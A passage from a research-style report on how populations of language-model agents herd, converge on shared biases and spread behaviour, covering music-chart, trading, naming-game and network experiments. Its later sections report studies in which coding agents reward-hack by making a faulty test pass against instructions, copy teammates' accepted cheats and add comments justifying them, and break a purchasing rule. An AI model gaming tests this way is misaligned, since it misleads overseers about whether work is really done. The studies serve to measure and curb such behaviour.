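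The Committee's clearest example involves consumers' agents moving money between accounts. If millions of agents watch the same interest rates, a small change at one bank could lead them to move a large volume of deposits in an evening. Every customer might benefit, but the bank would have far less time to find the cash than if people had moved their savings over several weeks. The agents would be responding alike to the same information, which is closer to the Q-learners' shared mistake than to copying. The Committee also discussed agents that reinforce one another's behaviour, but gave no market example.

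Over these thirteen months, the officials changed their forecast much more than their description of the present. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Committee still judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions appeared limited. It was concerned because agents were becoming more capable, firms planned to use them, and developers had struggled to control them in recent incidents. It reported no run or crash caused by learning agents. Hedge funds helped amplify the sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections by cutting their borrowing, a familiar mechanism that doesn't require AI.

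Anand and colleagues write that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. That figure is higher than the limited use described above would suggest, probably because it counts something different. A firm can use machine learning to forecast a price and still trade on the forecast by a fixed rule within fixed limits. Such a program can amplify a fall, as the one in 2010 did, but the ECB experiment tested investors that learn for themselves when to leave.

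More direct evidence may come from *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In this market, language-model agents will manage portfolios, and researchers will compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules. BIS wants to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify shocks under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour.

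## Do populations of language-model agents herd?

Populations of language-model agents herd more strongly than people do in some experiments, but hardly follow the crowd in others, even when following it would benefit them. Much of the difference seems to come from what each agent reads just before it decides.

### Adapting by reading

A reinforcement learner adapts by changing its estimates, or the weights of its network, after each reward. A language-model agent usually keeps the same weights and adapts only to the text it is given, such as messages from other agents, a list of past trades or a count of likes. Its answer then becomes part of the text that other agents read, which creates a feedback loop.

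How much a group of language-model agents amplifies a change depends on how far each model's answer shifts when its input shows that others have shifted. These agents have no learning rate that a designer could lower, but the designer controls what each agent sees. Experimenters control this too, so they can hide the other agents' choices to test whether agents are copying each other or responding to a shared cause.

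### Forty-eight unknown songs

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a test of this kind with people, known as the Music Lab. They divided participants among separate online "worlds" that offered the same 48 songs by unknown bands. Each of their two experiments had eight worlds where people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song, and one where they could not. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict where people saw the counts, especially in the second experiment, which listed the most popular songs first.

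Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and gave the agents titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent looked at all 48 titles, picked exactly four, read their lyrics, and said whether it would recommend each song to others. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

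Each model populated 17 worlds, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. One was an independent world of 1,440 agents who saw no counts. The other 16 had 720 agents each. Eight of these had weak influence, with the counts visible and the titles in random order, and eight had strong influence, with the titles sorted by count. The independent world shows how similar the agents' choices are without any influence, so any departure from it must come from the counts or the sorting.

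### How far, and how unpredictably?

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures, both based on each song's share of all the recommendations in its world.

Divergence measures how far songs' shares of recommendations in an influence world differ from their shares in the independent world. For each recommendation in the influence world, the recommended song's share there is divided by its share in the independent world. Divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero when the shares are identical. The 13 models averaged 1.19 under strong influence. A world would score about that much if songs that together received 30 per cent of recommendations in the independent world received all of them in the influence world, in the same proportions to one another.

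Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds of the same kind, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Under strong influence it was 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's share of 2.1 per cent. Turning one world's chart into another's would require moving 57 per cent of the recommendations to different songs, compared with 7 per cent for two groups of agents who saw no counts.

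By the first measure, the models diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. The ratio is lower under strong influence because sorting the list raised the models' divergence by about 65 per cent but, as these figures imply, nearly quadrupled people's.

Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did under strong influence, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. The five models that reason in writing before they answer were on average only modestly less predictable than people, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. The other eight models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

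The choices of the first 30 agents in a world show how much early luck mattered. This table gives correlations between songs' shares under strong influence, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Population | Final shares and independent shares | First 30 agents' shares and everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
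| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma worlds, the choices of the first 30 agents in effect determined the chart for the 690 who followed. Under weak influence, people's later choices matched the songs' independent appeal (0.74) much better than they matched the choices of the first 30 participants (0.32). For 12 of the 13 models, later choices matched those of the first 30 agents better than they matched the songs' independent appeal.

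More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between divergence and a model's score on a general index of capability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation is borderline and could be due to chance. Capability, size, training and the use of written reasoning vary together across these 13 models, so the comparison cannot show which of them protects against herding. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but say that harder tasks, persuasion between agents or penalties for dissent could have the opposite effect.

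### Do the cascades correct themselves?

Herding does less damage if later choices move back towards what people would have chosen alone. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

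Among the models, the change was upward in some worlds and downward in others, and under strong influence it averaged about zero. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call these "runaway cascades", though they grant that a longer run might have corrected them. The label fits Gemma 3 4B better than GPT-5, because GPT-5's populations hardly strayed, and a change near zero means less when there is little to correct.

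Part of the herding came from limiting each agent to reading four songs, because no agent can come to like a song that none of them picks. When agents could read 12 songs, divergence under strong influence fell in every model, from 1.19 to 0.75 on average. When Hashemi and colleagues made sampling less random, average divergence rose slightly in the eight models without written reasoning, from 1.62 to 1.75.

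The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study, as its authors acknowledge. The human participants listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could try as many as they liked. No group of people did the models' version of the task. These differences do not affect the comparisons between models, or between worlds with and without counts. But each population ran on a single model, so the experiment does not show how a mixture of models would behave.

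The task also had no right answer and no reward for accuracy. An agent can reasonably treat a high count as evidence of quality, but it errs, as in an information cascade, when it counts copied choices as independent opinions.

### Popularity or position?

A news-feed experiment from the same year points to a different cause, an item's position in the feed. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) describe agents that browsed a simulated feed of 48 items, modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The experimenters reshuffled the feed at every visit and varied whether agents could see how many likes an item had. Agents endorsed almost nothing outside the top few slots, even when items lower down had many likes. Among the top items, having any likes made an endorsement more likely, but the number of likes made no systematic difference.

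In the music experiment, most models picked about equally from all 48 positions when they saw no counts, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the top ones. Under weak influence, where the order was random, visible counts alone pulled all 13 models away from their independent choices.

Agents probably read the options differently in the two tasks. An agent that must choose exactly four songs has a reason to compare all 48 titles, which are short, while an agent in a feed can endorse what it sees first and stop. The models may also have differed, but Pierucci and colleagues give few details of the unpublished manuscript they summarise. If likes work as they report, their effect would also fade over time, because once every item has a like, having one no longer favours any item, whereas a running total still separates the most popular items from the rest.

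The preference for top slots in the news-feed result leads to herding only if a platform shows all agents the same order. When the feed is reshuffled at every visit, this preference favours different items each time, which spreads attention out. If the shared order follows popularity, the effects of position and popularity reinforce each other, and 12 of the 13 models in the music experiment did diverge further when the list was sorted. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the ranking could steer a whole population without persuasive content or large numbers of likes.

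Hashemi and colleagues propose separating the two causes by listing the least popular songs first. Agents drawn by position would then choose unpopular songs, while those drawn by popularity would choose songs from the bottom of the list.

### Investors that ignore the crowd

Financial experiments have produced much less herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) took a study that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and repeated it with four language models released in 2024 and early 2025.

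An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Eight traders act one after another, and each sees the past trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Before every trade, each trader states what it would do on a good signal and on a bad one. A trader is herding if it would buy on either signal after others have mostly bought.

Whether herding is profitable depends on the price. In one version, the market maker, who sets the price, knows that every trader has a signal. The price therefore reflects all earlier trades, and a trader should always follow its own signal. The professionals did so fully in 46 per cent of decisions and the models in 61 per cent. The models sometimes ignored their signal too, but only to trade against the crowd.

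In the other version, the market maker thinks there is probably no news, so the price moves too little. After several purchases the asset is still cheap, and buying can be right even on a bad signal. In a later version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, divide the human decisions more finely, which allows this comparison:

| Share of decisions when herding can pay | Professionals | Models | Models told when herding pays |
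|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal fully | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herd when it pays | 4% | 0% | 47% |
| Herd when it does not pay | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything else | 43% | 3% | 34% |

The models never herded, although herding would have been profitable in 37 per cent of their decisions. The professionals herded in only 6 per cent of theirs, so the models had a small advantage in this respect. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from other behaviour, such as declining to trade regardless of the signal.

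The models' written reasoning shows why they ignored the crowd. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal meant the asset had a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, so its expected value was 30 and selling would earn 32. It had left out the earlier trades. Including them raised the expected value to 83 even with a bad signal, so selling would lose 21 on average. An agent like this resists the crowd because it overlooks evidence, so its resistance isn't a sign of good judgment.

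Hansen and Lee describe the models in the last column as guided towards profit-maximising decisions. The prompt for these models stated outright when herding was optimal. With it, they herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Prompts that told the agents more generally to make money, either as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits or as robo-advisers that maximise payoff, had little effect on their behaviour.

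A trading firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore bring out herding that the original model did not show. It could not just copy the prompt, because nobody in a real market knows for certain when the crowd is right. Hansen and Lee also point out that profitable herding can help because it moves prices towards the truth faster, although it also makes price swings more abrupt.

The study also found a shared error. When the experimenters made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A market full of agents running the older model would have moved sharply in one direction without any agent observing the others.

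*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* reported that agents resisted bubbles both in markets that ran on one model and in markets that mixed several. In those markets, as in Hansen and Lee's, agents could calculate a value from numbers in the prompt. The agents in the music experiment had only a title and a persona's tastes to help them judge songs, and the count was the only hard number they were given, which may be why they followed it. If so, herding is most likely where quality is hard to calculate, as in product recommendations or the review of scientific papers.

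### What changes as the group grows?

In some tasks, agents are meant to agree, and the question is what they agree on. In the naming game, randomly paired agents each choose a word and score points if their words match. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) uses the game to study groups of different sizes.

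Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents remembered at most their last five encounters and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. With two words to choose from, an agent could have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, and could then simulate large groups without running the model again. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's August 2026 announcement of the results for City St George's, University of London.

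Groups often settled on a word that their members did not favour at the start. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the group grew. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences on "her" and "his", but two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two models' groups settled on "his".

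A model with no initial preference between two words can still respond unevenly to later experience. Suppose that, after mismatches, agents switch to one word slightly more readily than to the other, which moves the group 2 percentage points towards that word in every round. If 24 agents begin by choosing at random, chance typically puts them 10 points away from an even split, and an early lead for the other word can lead the group to settle on it. With 10,000 agents, the typical gap is only half a point, so the 2-point shift outweighs it and the group settles on the favoured word.

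In nearly every case, larger groups became more predictable until the outcome was certain, which is evidence against the idea that adding agents makes a population erratic. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. The exceptions were two of the 11 word pairs, for which large Llama groups kept using both words instead of agreeing on one. Testing at one size can still mislead a developer about another, because a group of four Llama agents leaned the opposite way from a group of a thousand.

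Bias here means a gap between what agents prefer alone and what they settle on together, and this gap need not conflict with human values. The agents also earn more when they agree, so the process is closer to a bank run than to agents copying each other because others' choices carry information.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how much an agent's likelihood of adopting an opinion rises with the group's support for it. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, this effect stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. A large group may therefore be at least as likely as a small one to keep a majority view that its members would not have chosen alone.

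### How many voices does each agent hear?

Language-model agents cannot take in everything that a large group writes, so much depends on whose messages reach them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, describe this with a single number, the attention width, written here as w. Each source gets a score, which is how much of its output the agent is exposed to, multiplied by the source's standing in the network. The agent then gives each source a share of its attention:

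share = score^(1/w) ÷ the sum of score^(1/w) over all sources

Suppose an agent has three sources with scores of 4, 2 and 1. When the width w is 1, they get 57, 29 and 14 per cent of its attention. The first source gets 90 per cent when w is 0.3 and 41 per cent when w is 3. In the experiments, the researchers set w themselves. Their software showed each agent only the highest-weighted sources that together made up 90 per cent of its attention.

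Liu and colleagues measure how many independent opinions the group's final estimate is worth. In their mathematical model, it is worth at most eight, even with a million agents, if attention is narrow enough and one source dominates. With wide attention, it is worth as many opinions as there are agents, but only if every agent hears the same number of others and the links run both ways. In a star network of 24 agents, where one hub is linked to all the rest, their formula gives fewer than four opinions however wide the attention.

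Liu and colleagues tested this on HiddenBench, a set of problems in which each of 24 agents holds a different clue. They placed a confident agent with the wrong answer at the centre of the network. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden enemy, the gain was 61 points. Accuracy collapsed under narrow attention only when the misleading agent was at the centre, and adding more agents did not dilute that agent's influence.

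They also tried a remedy that keeps the width narrow. Each source carries a penalty, called a "price", that rises when the source gets more than an equal share of the group's attention. A higher penalty lowers the source's weight in the next round. On HiddenBench, accuracy rose from 10 to 61 per cent during the discussion. In the shorter Werewolf games, it rose only from 5 to 18 per cent.

Most of the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the size of these gains may differ with stronger models. The theorem that connects real agents to the mathematical model applies only if agents keep giving some weight to their first opinion, which the agents in these discussions did not have to do. The evidence here for a link between attention and accuracy therefore comes from the experiments.

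Spreading attention evenly helps when the most prominent agent is wrong, as it was by design here, but it could do harm when that agent has better information than the rest. In another task from the study, agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. Networks of 50 agents ended with about 11 fewer clashes when the stronger models were at the centre than when they were at the edge.

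## Can one agent's bad behaviour spread through a group?

The agents that followed a chart of popular songs broke no rules, but agents can also copy conduct that their instructions forbid. The best-studied example is reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by breaking the rules of the task. Experiments in 2026 showed that reward hacking can spread from one coding agent to another but often dies out.

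Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. In the main experiments, every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed because the test required a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so any agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

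The three main rates come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

Copying cannot explain the rise from 7 to 33 per cent, because there was nothing yet to copy. Vaid traced the rise to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their work would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. This is a shared cause, since identical agents reacted alike to the same words. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a harmless parallel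 in which 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment chose the same name for a new branch of their code.

The 94 per cent figure needs a fair comparison. Only 4 per cent of agents cheated when the record held nothing but honest work, but live teammates had written those records, so chance did not decide who saw a cheat. Teams without a cheater may simply have had problems that were less tempting to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid chose what each agent saw:

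| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example produced most of the effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Permission or imitation?

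An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a method that works and gets a sign that the group tolerates the cheat. To separate these two influences, Vaid kept the cheat identical and changed only its label. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents copied it. The share fell to 68 per cent when the record included a further line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

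Permission therefore matters, and the sentence about acceptance shows that it can influence agents without an example. But the method must matter too, because two thirds of agents still copied a cheat after reading about the penalty, when the cheat was the only code they could see that passed.

One result does not fit the permission account well. Lone agents cheated more often when they were shown a working cheat as an anonymous snippet (12 of 60, up from 4 of 60), but attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The way the cheat was written may have weakened the effect, because in another experiment agents copied cheats written by real agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84).

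Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once others have seen it. That may be right, but seeing the rejected cheat may have had little effect. The 34 per cent rate is close to that of teams with an empty record, and this experiment had no comparison group that hadn't seen a cheat.

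In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under an environmental rule. The agents had no method to learn, because they could break the rule just by recommending a cheaper supplier. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models. News that a peer had been fined had a larger effect in the opposite direction. For example, when the rule carried a small fine, this news raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent.

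### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid tested how far a cheat could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, again using gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, which left 191 live agents.

On the first of two problems, 11 per cent of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those with none.

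The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the live agents, so most of the 11 per cent that cheated first must have done so without seeing its code. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment. When agents saw only the code of six honest teammates, and saw it fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated.

Two different processes could raise the share from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. In the first, each round has 1.4 times as much cheating as the last, and the spread sustains itself. In the second, outside causes add 11 percentage points of new cheating every round, and each instance of cheating leads to only 0.75 more in the next. The share would then go from 11 to 19, 25 and 30 per cent, level off at 44, and fade once the outside causes stopped.

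The second process is amplification with a gain below one. It seems closer to Vaid's setup of the networks, because the planted agent kept cheating and honest code kept failing throughout. To tell which process was at work, an experimenter would have to remove both causes and see whether the cheating continued.

### What held the cheating back

A planted agent also cheated in every round of the networks' second problem, but no other agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. The rise to 30 per cent therefore comes from a single problem and is weak evidence of how often cheating would spread on others.

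Honest agents could also slow the spread. When the 64 planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12 per cent rather than 30 per cent after three rounds. But they made up a quarter of each network, and a real group may have a smaller share of agents willing to warn others.

In small teams, a warning in the team chat worked better if it came before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After one warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was already marked as accepted. When there was no label, more warnings reduced cheating further. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. The location of the warning also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect.

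The habit also mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if its first record had been empty. The models' weights never changed, so most of the habit depended on text that the fresh agent did not receive. Training a later model on such conversations might preserve the habit, but Vaid leaves this as an open problem.

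### Does a cheat survive without its source?

Most of Vaid's experiments began with a planted cheat. The main exception was the teams of 4 and 16, where live agents produced the first cheats themselves. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also created their first cheaters on purpose, by training small models with reinforcement learning, but then removed them. A clean agent read several of the cheater's passing submissions before writing its own code. The clean agent's passing submissions then became the examples for a second clean agent, and so on for six steps.

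Suppose a small fraction x of the shared submissions are cheats, and each agent reads k submissions. The chance of reading a cheat is about kx. If an agent that reads one cheats with probability θ, and agents that read none pass with probability u, then cheats make up about kθx/u of the next agent's passing work. The fraction is multiplied at each step by

R = kθ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the gain of the chain, R, is 0.63 if agents pass 80 per cent of the time without cheating, and 1.67 if they pass 30 per cent of the time. Among agents that are equally willing to copy, a cheat can therefore die out on easy work but spread on hard work, where there are fewer honest examples to dilute it.

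The experiments broadly agreed. On the full set of problems, honest submissions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a clean agent solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheat became more common. Agents in those chains had added comments justifying the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive from step to step. Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for examples with such comments and below one for examples without them. Cheating declined instead of growing when honest solutions made up about half of the candidate submissions.

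With several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, a cheat on hard problems can persist after its source is gone. Cheating grew markedly only with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the persuasive comments became widespread. Vaid's tests were an extreme case because no honest solution could pass them and dilute the cheats. The 94 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the danger where most tests are sound.

### Which models copy?

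Hu and colleagues ranked the models very differently than Vaid did. This table shows how often agents cheated after reading ten submissions from the more contagious of the two trained cheaters. The last column covers only agents that failed on their first attempt, saw the test results and tried again.

| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
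| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | 25% |

In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied and Anthropic's did not. Here, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most on the first attempt, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies tested different model versions, and versions from the same company can differ greatly, as Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 do.

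The instructions also differed, as Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a way to report the fault, while Hu and colleagues included no such rule and presented the examples as a team's past solutions. Vaid's agents could also run the visible tests before submitting, so the last column is the closer comparison, and GPT-5.5 no longer looks immune there. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate may also mean that a model could not make the cheat work. That cannot explain Claude Opus 5.5's low rate, because it identified the fault every time.

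### Ideas and good conduct

Unlike a cheat, which spreads partly because it solves the next agent's problem, an idea has to persuade agents to adopt it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. If each encounter passes on the idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents, which means at least seven if p is 16 per cent.

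Papadopoulos and colleagues used a search procedure to find effective wordings, some of which then spread through ten successive agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. The content also tended to drift, and one message about American dominance turned into a remark about the hardware and operating system the agents were running on. The researchers judge the risk to be real but limited at present.

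Agents may also pick up bad behaviour that nobody designed to spread. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents became more antisocial after playing three-player games in which the players' interests partly conflict, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made this worse.

Good behaviour also spreads. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a group. A Qwen model that never cooperated on its own always cooperated alongside four cooperative models and an elected manager. Without a manager, the cooperative majority could still get one defector in a group of five to cooperate, but not two.

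## What does the research agenda on multi-agent stability ask for, and which remedies have been tested?

Honest warnings slowed the spread of cheating among coding agents, but they help only where agents read one another's notes. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues proposed a broader research programme to work out when groups of learning agents become unstable, find ways to monitor and stabilise them, and help governments regulate systems that keep adapting after release.

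The regulatory proposals are the most concrete. Rules could force agents to pause or return to earlier policies whenever the group's behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, they could also control whether agents update at the same time, limit the size and frequency of updates, or cap how many agents interact. The cap could be a technical restriction or a charge that rises with crowding. Hammond and colleagues also want new documentation, because the usual "model card" describes a fixed model. "Reward reports" would cover systems that keep learning, and "ecosystem graphs" would show which products depend on the same models and data.

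They presented all this as future work. Only the forced pause had a clear precedent, since stock exchanges already halt trading after sharp price moves.

### New money and new test environments

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency jointly offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and oversight of deployed populations. Stability is part of the second priority, which includes studying how agent networks fail or become volatile.

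The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, explains that most groups of agents today work for one owner, but it seeks research on agents with different owners. This emphasis is sensible because several remedies that have worked so far, such as AlphaStar's league of old opponents, needed someone in charge of every agent. The call offers grants of up to $1 million from a total of $10 million. It excludes research that advocates specific legislation, which leaves much of the 2025 agenda's regulatory direction to others. The funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026.

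Schmidt Sciences describes the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the bottleneck. It wants researchers to study frontier-model agents that interact over long periods, with tools, memory and limited budgets. The market that BIS is building with two central banks is one such environment. Breeden has suggested a "digital twin" of the financial system, in which supervisors could simulate how its participants affect one another.

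In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

### Seven remedies

| Remedy | Mainly helps against | Evidence so far | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller learning steps | Overshoot | Proofs for simple games | Slow response to real changes |
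| More exploration | Endless cycles | Proofs for slow Q-learners | Agents often choose worse actions |
| Fewer links | Strong combined influence | Proofs and simulations | Useful information spreads less |
| Diverse models | One model's errors | Simulated markets | Little help if agents share other rules |
| A constant quantity | Chaos | Theory for small games | The group may cycle for ever |
| Rewards for the shared outcome | Conflicting interests | Traffic simulations | Owners may gain by opting out |
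| Circuit breakers | Fast, one-sided reactions | Exchanges and simulations | Ordinary activity stops too |

Smaller steps stop drivers on the two roads from overshooting, but they also slow the response to real changes. If drivers with a gain of −2 cut their learning rate thirtyfold, the gain would become 0.9, and they would respond far too slowly to a closed bridge. Limiting how often agents update, rather than how far, can backfire if each update is then a large correction based on old data.

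Staggering the updates is more promising. Suppose a population's combined correction is three times the imbalance, a gain of −2. If the agents instead update in ten successive groups, each seeing the result of the previous group's move, then each group removes 30 per cent of the remaining imbalance, and less than 3 per cent is left after all ten have moved. But if all ten groups use figures from before the first group moved, they overshoot as much as if they had updated together.

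Exploration and sparse links can make Q-learners settle, but neither is easy to adjust. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which changing the exploration rate caused abrupt changes in the number and stability of a game's equilibria, with potentially unlimited losses in performance. Designers should therefore retest the group after each change. Cutting links is hardly possible when traders all face the same price, and it helps little if the remaining links all lead to one misleading hub.

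### Learning rules that keep something constant

Hammond and colleagues point to early work on adding "conservation laws" to learning, so that some quantity never changes as the agents adapt. Matching Pennies has such a quantity when both players learn by multiplicative weights in infinitely small steps. If p and q are their probabilities of choosing heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. The players therefore move round a closed loop, which makes their behaviour predictable even though it never settles.

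Whenever both players update at once with steps of ordinary size, the product shrinks and the players swing closer and closer to the extremes. A learning rule that kept the product constant would prevent this.

It is less clear how the method would work for a large group. When only two probabilities change, one constant quantity confines the players to a curve, where chaos is impossible, but when a hundred change, the players can still move in 99 dimensions. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask how the method scales to larger systems.

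### Can a charge make things worse?

Rewarding agents for the shared outcome had mixed results in the traffic simulations. A regulator could impose the more precise version, which penalizes each agent for the delay it causes, as a congestion price.

But a charge can also create overshoot. On the two roads, travel time is proportional to the number of cars, so the total delay a driver causes others is about equal to their own travel time. Charging drivers for that delay doubles every difference between the roads, which doubles a, the strength of the population's reaction. Traffic on identical roads with a = 6 would settle without the charge, but with it a becomes 12 and the traffic swings forever.

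The charge is unnecessary in this example because the equilibrium already minimises total travel time, but the same risk exists where a charge is useful. A regulator could reduce that risk by basing the charge on average traffic over several weeks, so that the price does not jump with each morning's imbalance.

### Does diversity prevent crashes?

If agents move together because they run on the same model, the obvious remedy is to use different models. Kohli, an independent researcher, tested this in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), using a simulated market where AI agents manage clients' savings.

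Each client's agent divides money between 20 shares and cash. Its view of which shares will do well combines a part common to all AI models, a part specific to its model provider, a part specific to the client, and a tendency to expect recent returns to continue. Kohli used real market shares from September 2026, when one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of chatbot use. Leaving aside the response to recent returns, the number of independent opinions among a very large number of clients is

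1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients (0.4), ρ is the share of the rest that is common to all models (0.48), and H is the chance that two clients use the same provider (0.66). The result is about 2. Even if no two clients used the same provider, it would rise only to 3.5, because the models have so much in common.

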